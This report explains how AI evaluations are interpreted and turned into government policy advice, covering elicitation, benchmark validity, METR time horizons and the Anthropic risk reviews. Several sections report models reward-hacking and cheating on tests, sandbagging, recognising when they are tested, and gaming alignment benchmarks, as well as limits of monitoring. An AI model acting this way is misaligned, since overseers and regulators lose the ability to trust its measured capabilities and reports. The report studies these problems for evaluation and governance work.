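# The shortage of people who can interpret AI evaluations and turn them into policy recommendations

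## What is the job of turning AI evaluations into policy advice?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, and government institutes run them to find out what a new model could help a criminal or hostile state do. Lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report their safety evaluations publicly (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*).

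An AI evaluation produces a score, a transcript or a difference between two groups of people, but an official needs a judgement about whether to act and under which legal power. A bridging role is a job that requires both interpreting evaluations and writing policy recommendations from them. Government testing bodies, ministries, think tanks, non-profit groups, auditors and AI companies all have work of this kind. *Technical governance*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes most of them among its employers. Several experts consulted for the guide named being a "bridge" between technical and policy conversations as one of the most useful skills in the field.

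### The kinds of evaluation

AI evaluations differ in how closely they resemble real use. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk to an audience in Washington, Wei (2025) described the levels that he and his colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, use to sort them. Each higher level brings the test closer to what a person would actually do with the model, and requires more money, time and expert labour.

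The multiple-choice benchmark is on the bottom rung. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions used to score and compare AI systems, and in this kind the model picks from given answers. Wei's examples include MMLU and GPQA, two collections of knowledge questions. Writing good questions takes effort from specialists, but scoring a new model afterward costs little.

The next step up is the open-ended benchmark, in which the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. Many answers may be acceptable, so testers write a rubric listing what a good answer must contain. They often use a second language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to mark the answers.

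The next kind of evaluation is the long task, in which a model must complete many steps towards one goal. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, developed a version for scientific work. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes one task in which the model must write out every step for engineering a petunia that resists a pesticide and does not spread the new gene through its pollen. A second model marks the plan from 0 to 10 against a rubric written by specialists, and a score of 5 or more counts as feasible. By that measure, 86 per cent of the plans from o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, were feasible. Specialists then re-marked a small sample of the plans marked feasible, drawn from the tested models, and lowered the scores of more than 70 per cent of them. One common reason was that the rubric required the plan to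 name the specific DNA carrier that takes the gene into the plant, but the marking model tended to accept a generic one. A biologist would have to judge whether that omission would spoil the experiment, and nobody could tell from the percentage alone that the issue had come up.

The top level of evaluation is the uplift study, an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. One group gets the model and the other only the internet, and both attempt the same task, sometimes for weeks. RAND has used a similar approach to study whether models would help a malicious actor make a biological weapon. Pencharz and colleagues call uplift studies the gold standard, but also slow and costly. Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had run 16 of them; the median study had 110 participants and the smallest fewer than 20. The results still need careful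 interpretation, because a developer may update the model partway through the trial and people in the comparison group may use AI tools on their own.

The ladder sorts tests of what a model can do. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), lists several other kinds of evaluation. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weak points. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so, and an official who confuses the two findings could choose the wrong remedy.

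### Who runs the tests and who uses them

Developers test their own models, and several have published frameworks that tie the results to risk thresholds. Third-party evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce also test the models. Third-party testing may grow, since American AI companies agreed in October 2026 to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

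The British and American government bodies matter most here. UK AISI is a directorate of the science ministry. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share them. Its reliance on companies' cooperation became clear in September 2026, when reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. By October, the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

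Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, and NIST has announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release. The office is responsible for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the office took in 2026.

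The intended users are a different group of people. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Ministries draft rules, spend money and negotiate with other governments. Legislators write statutes and question ministers. Most of these people will never run a test, and many work far from anyone who does. In the United States, that distance has become a reason to reorganise. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, from October 2026, relays a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials out of the testing office. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the office's leadership closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

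### The chain from test to decision

Getting from a test to a decision takes six steps. The table below shows who usually does each one, though in a small team one person may do four or five of them.

| Step | What it produces | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A score or an observed behaviour, with a record of the test conditions | Evaluators: engineers and subject specialists |
| Interpretation | A statement of what the result establishes about the model, and how firmly | Bridging role, checking with the evaluators |
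| Estimate of real-world risk | A judgement of who could do what harm, and how likely it is | Bridging role, with specialists in the threat |
| Options | A short list of policy levers, the powers an official can actually use | Bridging role, with lawyers and policy officials |
| Recommendation | One option, with reasons, costs and the degree of confidence | Bridging role |
| Decision | Action, or a choice not to act | Minister, regulator or legislature |

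UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated computer network of a fictional company with valuable research to steal. Two OpenAI models broke through it in December 2026, the first time the institute used it, and one of them took just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

The institute's finding could understate or overstate the danger. The institute told readers to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". When a model fails at something, testers cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or whether they failed to draw it out, so *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) concludes that tests of behaviour give only a lower bound on what a model could do. But the simulated network had no human defenders, and the testers had removed the safeguards that normally stop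 a model from assisting in attacks. Reporting only the first point will alarm a minister more than the evidence warrants, and reporting only the second will be too reassuring.

An adviser cannot estimate the risk from the test alone. They must also know who can get the model without its safeguards, how many real companies do not monitor their networks, and whether attackers already have cheaper methods. Wei complains that many evaluations just "spit out a number" without modeling the harm. The adviser needs a risk estimate to compare policy options, which in this case might include requesting information from the developer, setting conditions on who may use the model, or helping the most exposed companies.

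The evaluators' own guidance often ends early in this chain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explains in detail how to choose a benchmark, draw out a model's best performance and debug the code, but it places the interpretation of results outside its scope. That limit is reasonable for a technical manual, but it leaves interpretation, the second row of the table, to whoever receives the numbers. Mistakes at this step are common. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes companies that test a model on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then make sweeping claims about its reasoning, while such claims increasingly influence regulators.

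Occasionally the whole process of turning test results into policy advice happens in public within days. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote a four-page letter to the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published it the next day. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports some of the test results behind the institute's warning: the length of cyber task that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, by February it was doubling in under five, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. The letter's conclusion went well beyond cyber tasks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control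 them.

Burnham quoted that hedge in full to a parliamentary committee. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV, shortened it to "not certain". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he decided to create and chair a cabinet committee on AI, to call for four international guardrails, including checks on developers by independent experts, and to seek an agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A doubling time for cyber tasks does not by itself imply any of these decisions. Somebody had to argue from the doubling time to the decisions, and a bridging role exists to make sure that argument is good.

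### Where the bridging role sits in technical AI governance

The job is part of a wider field that Reuel and colleagues call technical AI governance, which they define as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". They use "technical" to mean work from mathematics, engineering, the physical sciences and related fields, and "governance" to mean the processes through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. People in this field can identify where a government needs to step in, inform the choice among possible measures, and invent new ones, such as a better method for outside auditors to examine a model.

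They also divide the field into six capacities:

- assessment, the evaluation of systems and their effects on society;
- access to models and data for outsiders;
- verification of what developers claim;
- security against theft and tampering;
- operationalization, the translation of principles, laws and policy goals into technical requirements;
- ecosystem monitoring, the tracking of how AI develops and spreads.

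The bridging role belongs mainly to the second of the three uses, informing decisions, but it also draws on assessment and operationalization. It does not fit operationalization exactly. Reuel and colleagues describe operationalization as starting from a goal and working down to a rule, whereas a person in a bridging role more often starts from a test and works up to advice. In practice the two meet at the options step, where a badly chosen threshold can defeat a rule's purpose. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the American chip controls of October 2022, which restricted chips above a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip of the same underlying design, with one specification altered to fall below the threshold. Reuel and colleagues raise a similar worry that a licensing scheme that requires safety tests while the tests are unreliable could create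 a false sense of security.

The other mismatch is that part of the job lies outside the definition. Knowing which committee has jurisdiction, or when a minister will have ten minutes to read, is neither engineering nor mathematics, but it is half of the work, and a field that trains and rewards technical research has no particular reason to teach it. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) hints at the resulting imbalance. Its screening of almost 80,000 titles and abstracts found little work on evaluating AI in foreign policy, and that work focused overwhelmingly on assessment rather than the other capacities. Foreign policy is only one domain, and an unusually secretive one, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

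### What people mean by a shortage

80,000 Hours writes that policy organisations need more staff who can, among other things, assess a model evaluation report, and that there are "far more roles open than people qualified to fill them". Such statements can contain three separate claims, each of which would need different evidence.

One possibility is that too few people can both interpret AI evaluations and turn them into policy recommendations, making the combination scarcer than either skill alone. If so, employers would leave posts empty or fill them with people who can do half the job, and courses and fellowships would be the natural response. Whether this is the problem depends partly on how much technical knowledge the job requires, since 80,000 Hours says that people with a bachelor's degree in computer science often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington.

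Another possibility is that there are too few jobs. Capable people would then compete for a handful of positions, and training more people would only add applicants. An employer can sincerely say that the government lacks such people while having no money to hire one, so the remark is not reliable evidence that candidates are scarce.

The third is a shortage of senior people. A junior analyst may interpret a test correctly and write a clear memo, but still lack the standing to tell a minister that the result does not support a planned announcement. That standing usually comes from years of seeing advice accepted, ignored and proved wrong, so a twelve-week programme cannot supply it, and a team can lose much of it when one person resigns. This shortage can also be mistaken for the second, because a team with nobody experienced enough to supervise newcomers has good reason not to advertise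 junior posts, however many applicants are waiting.

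## What must someone know to read an evaluation correctly?

Interpreting a result, the step where a bridging role begins, is mostly a matter of finding out how the testers got it. A competent reader asks six questions, each for a reason:

- Did the testers push the model to its best? A half-hearted test makes a capable model look harmless.
- Does the test measure what its name says? A high score on science questions is weak evidence that a model can do science.
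- Had the model seen the answers? Recall and skill can produce the same score.
- How many attempts did it get? An attacker who can retry needs only one success.
- How do people do on the same test? Without a human baseline, nobody can tell whether 60 per cent is poor or superb.
- Could the model tell that it was being tested? If it could, it may behave differently in real use.

A reader can ask all six questions without being able to build a test, but needs to know some statistics and enough about how testers work to notice what a report leaves out.

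### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, retries or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the benchmark's buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of a program's allotted memory. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its work step by step. With that scaffold, the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. An official who had seen only the first score might reasonably have decided that the risk needed no further attention.

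That model is long out of date, but testers still have to put in the effort. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's routine. Staff choose a scaffold and adjust it on a small practice set of tasks, then run the model on a separate, larger set so that the scaffold isn't tuned to the tasks being scored. They run every task six times, for about a thousand runs in all. Afterwards they check whether the model had a large enough token budget and repair any broken tasks. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

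In any evaluation report, a reader can look for the tools and budget the testers had, how much time they spent, and whether they switched off the developer's safeguards. Without those details, the reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or the limits of the testing.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the thing it is meant to measure. Stanford HAI works through the problem with GPQA, the collection of graduate-level science questions that Wei placed on the bottom rung of his ladder. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer whose model scores well on them might claim any of the following:

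| Claim | Does a high GPQA score support it? |
|---|---|
| The model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | For the most part |
| The model can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences | Only with more evidence, such as other subjects and open-ended questions |
| The model has general graduate-level reasoning | Largely not |

The score is the same in every row, and only the claim changes. Noticing that a claim has shifted from the first row to the third takes no mathematics, but someone does have to look up what the questions were. This matters in practice because the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to help classify the risk of general-purpose models.

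Safety tests have the same weakness. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan summarises advice published in November 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Many tests count how often a model refuses a request. A model that refused every question about suicide would do very well on such a test, but it would not direct a person in crisis to help. Anthropic also warned that results can shift with small design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and the order of the options. One model's narrow lead over another may therefore reflect the design of the test.

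Testing a model with single questions can also mislead, because a model that responds well to the first message may respond badly to the fifth, after a user has gradually changed the context. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that models now use tools, run code and carry context through long conversations, so some risks will never appear in reply to one prompt.

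### Leaked answers and human baselines

Developers train language models on a lot of text from the internet. If a benchmark's questions and answers were online before training, the model may have learned them, in which case the score measures memory. A reader should check when the questions came out and whether the testers kept some of them private. METR keeps tasks private, and when it tests an open model, it uses only hosting companies that promise to retain no data.

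A model can also pass without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a fault in the automatic marking. This is called reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and change the score where necessary. METR found many cases of cheating when it tested GPT-5 in 2025, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025*.

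A human baseline helps the reader interpret a model's score. Experts with PhDs answer only 65 per cent of GPQA's questions correctly, so a model scoring 65 per cent performs at their level. The reader should examine the baseline as carefully as the model's score, asking who the people were, what tools they had, and how the testers handled the results of people who gave up.

### Tests that a model can recognise

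A capable model may work out that it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart were already worried in 2024 that such a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, so that its developer would install weaker protections than the model needed. Evaluation awareness also affects propensity tests. Testers sometimes build a honeypot, a situation in which the model could apparently do harm unseen. Bad behaviour in a honeypot is informative, but good behaviour could mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test.

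Testers have since found partial checks. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. This kind of review works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's choices. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results might mislead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

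In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She writes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game those benchmarks. Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

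Tests of behaviour give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task has shown that it can, but a failure proves much less. The model may lack the ability, or it may have had a poor prompt, a missing tool, too small a budget, a broken task, a reason to hide what it can do, or bad luck.

The rule is good but has exceptions on both sides. A success can be false because the model may have memorised the answer, cheated, or been marked leniently, as happened with some of the petunia plans at the UK AI Security Institute. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing scores 25 per cent on average. Even a genuine success shows only that the model can do the task as set. Barnett and Thiergart stress that nobody knows in advance how well an ability shown in one setting will carry over to another.

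Testers' failures can also be stronger evidence than the rule suggests. Misuse evaluations test whether a particular kind of attacker could get dangerous help from the model, and the testers may be better at extracting it than that attacker is. They may have a version without safety training, or permission to train it specifically for the dangerous task. If a well-equipped team fails for weeks, an amateur will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle, but add that it is weaker when the attacker is a hostile state, which may have more skill than the testers, and that it fails if the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) leak, since everyone then has the same access.

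No such comparison is available for a model acting on its own initiative, because the model might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that evaluations could not put an upper bound on capability with the methods of the time. Developers have since had to argue for an upper bound anyway. Anthropic makes eight claims to support its case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, and the first is that they probably lack strong covert capabilities. In the same report, the company concedes that these capabilities could be stronger than it thinks. The upper bound is therefore now a matter of judgement, which a reader cannot verify from a score.

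### An invented example

In an invented example, testers plant a flaw in a program and ask a model to find it. The model fails all 20 attempts, and the summary states that it "could not find the flaw". The arithmetic here applies to any test with repeated attempts.

If a model's chance of success on each attempt is p, its chance of failing 20 times in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. A model with a 5 per cent success rate would fail all 20 attempts in about 36 per cent of tests. The chance of 20 straight failures falls to 5 per cent only when p reaches about 14 per cent, which is by convention the 95 per cent upper bound. So 20 straight failures are good evidence against a success rate above 14 per cent and weak evidence against anything lower. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound (here 15 per cent) without a calculator. To bring the bound below 1 per cent, the testers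 would need 299 failures and no successes.

A second team gives the model a debugger and a better prompt, and the model finds the flaw in 3 of 20 attempts. The measured rate is 15 per cent, but with so few attempts the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent.

| Test | Successes | Plausible success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
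| Plain prompt | 0 of 20 | 0 to 14% | 0 to 78% |
| Debugger and better prompt | 3 of 20 | 3 to 38% | 28 to 99% |

The last column matters most to anyone worried about misuse. A user with a 5 per cent chance of success per try, which the first test could not rule out, will succeed at least once in ten tries about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). This assumes the user can recognise a success. With a software flaw they often can, by running the attack and seeing whether the program crashes. With a laboratory procedure, testing each wrong answer might take weeks.

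The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is only partly true of real models. METR looked at GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group. Testers who make twenty attempts at one planted flaw therefore learn a good deal about how the model handles that flaw but very little about how it handles flaws in general, for which they would need twenty different programs.

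It is too early to conclude that the second team's tools explain its three successes, because the tools may have made no difference. If chance alone had scattered three successes among all 40 attempts, they would all have landed in the second batch about 12 per cent of the time. The second test did establish that the model can find this flaw, and a single genuine success would have been enough for that. The 14 per cent bound does not rule out the second team's result, because it holds only for the first team's setup and accounts for bad luck but not for a missing debugger.

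### "Half the time" in METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure of progress is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Models then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR named the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

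*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

In "27 hours, half the time," the 27 hours are how long the task would take a person who is new to the project, such as a new hire or freelancer. METR warns that someone who already knows the project may need much less time. Someone who hears the phrase may instead picture a machine that works unattended for a day and gets half its work right. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

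The 50 per cent success rate is also a choice, and the time horizon drops sharply at a stricter one. In May 2026 the longest horizon at 50 per cent was about 16 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At 80 per cent the same model's horizon was about four hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent is a low bar which reveals nothing about reliability. He is right for a payroll system or a hospital, but an attacker who can check the result and try again needs far less than 50 per cent. Whether that rate is high enough therefore depends on the policy question.

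The estimates for the strongest models are also noisy. Early in 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The model was close to the limit of what the test could measure. Few of the tasks were very long, and for the long ones METR more often had to guess how much time a person would need. In January it had enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and by May it was warning readers not to rely on any measurement above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, so a figure of 27 hours is now meaningful.

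Outsiders have tested how much the results depend on METR's choices:

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with the human uncertainty included. METR averages only successful human attempts, and counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. One possible bias remains untested: if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time itself could change.
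- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to ask whether a task that takes people longer is always harder for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps.
- Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human sample is small and biased, and concludes that the measure tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

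Witkin goes too far, because ErnestScribbler's results suggest that the direction and pace of improvement on this kind of task are fairly secure, even though the exact number of hours is not. Witkin's point about the tasks is stronger. METR says that they are cleaner than real work, and its November update included some that needed judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

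Data from inside the companies confirm the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. On that evidence, the length of real research task at which agents succeed half the time is a few hours, far short of 27. Naam calculates that models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and he puts the shortfall at more than thirtyfold. His comparison relies on a horizon extrapolated from a different index of model capability, so the multiple is less certain than the gap itself. Part of the gap is also to be expected, because staff at an AI company know their own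 projects well and so need less time for each task.

A fair one-sentence summary for a minister would be that the best public models succeed about half the time on self-contained software tasks that have checkable answers and would take a skilled newcomer more than three working days, and that the length of task they can complete at this success rate has been doubling every few months. This trend doesn't show how quickly any particular job will change.

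### The same verdict for a different reason

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. In METR's October opinion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right. An official who skimmed both documents would see that the developer and an independent evaluator had reached the same conclusion, and might consider the matter settled.

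Anthropic and METR had different reasons. Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, that its tests would probably have revealed it, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

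A judgement that risk is low might still hold for the next model if it rests on safeguards, but if it rests on limited capability, it expires as capability grows. At METR's doubling rate, software horizons would have more than doubled between mid-July and early December. A conclusion that a model is not capable enough also depends partly on what testers have not seen it do, which is weaker evidence than what they have seen. METR had also relied partly on limited capability a year earlier, when it accepted in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

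A careful reader would then ask what METR had been able to see. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much wider access to private data for a second review, on the risk that AI might speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company's policy treats the danger as approaching.

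## What turns a result into a recommendation a government can use?

An adviser who has read a result correctly knows what a model did under certain conditions. A minister wants to know whether to do anything about it, and may have a minute to find out. In his RAND talk, Wei gave testers three rules for closing that distance:

- Choose a capability that officials care about and have some power to act on.
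- Use a method that is as simple as possible while staying realistic.
- Present the result with a model of how the harm would happen, a threshold for too much risk, and a policy lever.

### Does starting from officials' concerns distort the tests?

RAND chooses which capability to test by asking whether demonstrating it would "activate policymaker attention and action". For that, policymakers must be concerned about the capability and have a policy tool to address it, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Wei admits that testers may therefore target capabilities that are "not the most concerning in isolation".

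Officials' concerns can lag behind the danger, as with automated AI research. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, recalled in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that the first company safety policies left it out. Some focused instead on a model that spreads across the internet and funds itself through fraud. Painter came to think automated research mattered more, because once AI systems improve themselves, nobody can say with confidence what they will be unable to do. A team that measured only what already worried officials would have had little reason to test for it.

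Officials' demands can also improve what gets measured. The EU's Code of Practice, which turns the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models into specific commitments, lists capabilities and tendencies that developers should assess. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks against that list. On average, 61.6 per cent of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to state false things as fact, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, so these benchmarks could not supply some of the evidence regulators had asked for. But the six benchmarks were mostly general knowledge and reasoning quizzes, and the sample left out hands-on tests like those METR and UK AISI run. The finding is a reason not to rely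 on off-the-shelf benchmarks, but it does not show that nobody tests for loss of control.

Pozniak and Sania go further than RAND in basing research on what governments need. They propose breaking the work of foreign ministries into small tasks that researchers can test, and leaving people to put the pieces back together. Their screening found only 12 relevant papers, although AI tools are already entering this work, so the need looks real. But they point out that states hide which tasks they use AI for, and that suppliers have commercial reasons to keep quiet. A research agenda built on officials' requests would cover only what officials are willing to describe.

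The rule distorts measurement if a testing body applies it to its whole budget, because the body will then find only dangers that somebody already worries about. It works much better for choosing which results to show a minister. Wei leaves some room for this, since he allows testers to point to new interventions as well as existing levers. A testing body could also reserve part of its time for hazards that no official has asked about.

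### Matching the method to the decision

How realistic a test must be depends on what an official will do with the result. A multiple-choice benchmark may be enough to justify a letter asking the developer for more information, since a mistaken letter does little harm. But clearing a model for release requires evidence that the model cannot do something, which testers struggle to prove with high confidence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The advice to keep the method simple is therefore riskiest when a minister wants reassurance.

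The choice of benchmark matters even more when it will be written into law. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that several key provisions of the EU's AI Act rely on benchmarks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how a system can win approval by scoring well on a test that is too easy or strategically designed, even though its real capabilities and risks are quite different from those the score implies. Before recommending a benchmark as a legal condition, an adviser should work out what would happen if developers optimized for it.

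### Why a precise number can leave an official less sure

Wei wants each result tied to a threshold as well as a risk model, to avoid what he calls the boiling frog. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release looks alarming, but a fixed threshold shows when the total increase has become large.

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed about a dozen engineers, evaluators and policy staff, and everyone in the policy group said that policy audiences needed clear takeaways. The team built a public tool whose summary view states what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. However, 96.5 per cent of the results they collected lacked at least one setting that another team would need to rerun the test. The tool helps with interpretation but does not estimate real-world risk or suggest a policy response, so an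 adviser still has to do both.

Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that decision-makers rarely lack technical detail, and that highly technical results without context can make them less certain what to do. They give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", which doesn't specify 11 per cent of what, for whom or under which conditions. Their paper promotes FRAME, a forum that runs trials of AI in everyday use for paying sponsors, and reports no experiment testing their argument.

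Fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people use information, holds that people store both the exact details of a message and its bottom-line meaning, or "gist", and decide mostly on the gist. *A scientific theory of gist communication and misinformation resistance* (Reyna, 2021) argues that this is why people can know the facts and still decide against them, and why a false story can be more persuasive than the truth when it makes better sense. *How Reasoning, Judgment, and Decision Making are Colored by Gist-based Intuition* (Corbin, Reyna and colleagues, 2015) adds that people rely more on gist as they gain experience, and that many biases in judgement grow along with that reliance.

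In *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024) asked 205 online workers to use a tool that helps people spot web links spread by coordinated misinformation campaigns. The tool might report that 52.37 per cent of a link's shares came from the most active tenth of accounts. Few people can interpret that figure; the gist is that it is suspiciously high. Participants who received the gist identified suspect links better than those who received the same information as numbers. The participants were not officials and the task was not policy, so this is indirect evidence that ministers would react the same way to AI evaluations.

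Giving only the gist is dangerous too, as the case of Iraq's aluminium tubes shows. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, describes how American intelligence learned in 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes. They were 81 millimetres wide, and the import ban covered tubes of that alloy wider than 75 millimetres because of their possible nuclear uses. In tests they broke at between 96,000 and 100,100 revolutions per minute, above the 90,000 at which a working centrifuge spins. These figures seemed to indicate a weapons programme, but nuclear engineers at the Department of Energy concluded that the tubes could not run reliably at a centrifuge's working speed. Broniatowski quotes a comparison with a car, which may rev briefly to 6,500 revolutions per minute without being able to cross the country at that engine speed.

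But the CIA also had a clear gist, that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program", and it reached the President. A plain conclusion can spread whether or not it is right. Broniatowski advises drawing the gist from experts in each relevant field, finding out why they disagree, and linking every detail to the conclusion it supports.

### What the adviser must know about institutions

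A recommendation also has to fit the government that receives it. The adviser needs to know who has the legal power to act, how long acting would take, what it would cost and who would object.

Governments often have less legal power than a recommendation assumes. UK AISI tests models only because companies agree to it, so a memo telling the minister to "require" a test would assume a power the minister doesn't have. Governments can also lose the powers a recommendation relies on. The 2023 US executive order on AI included provisions for safety evaluations, but a later administration revoked it, and any recommendation that depended on the order would have lost its legal basis.

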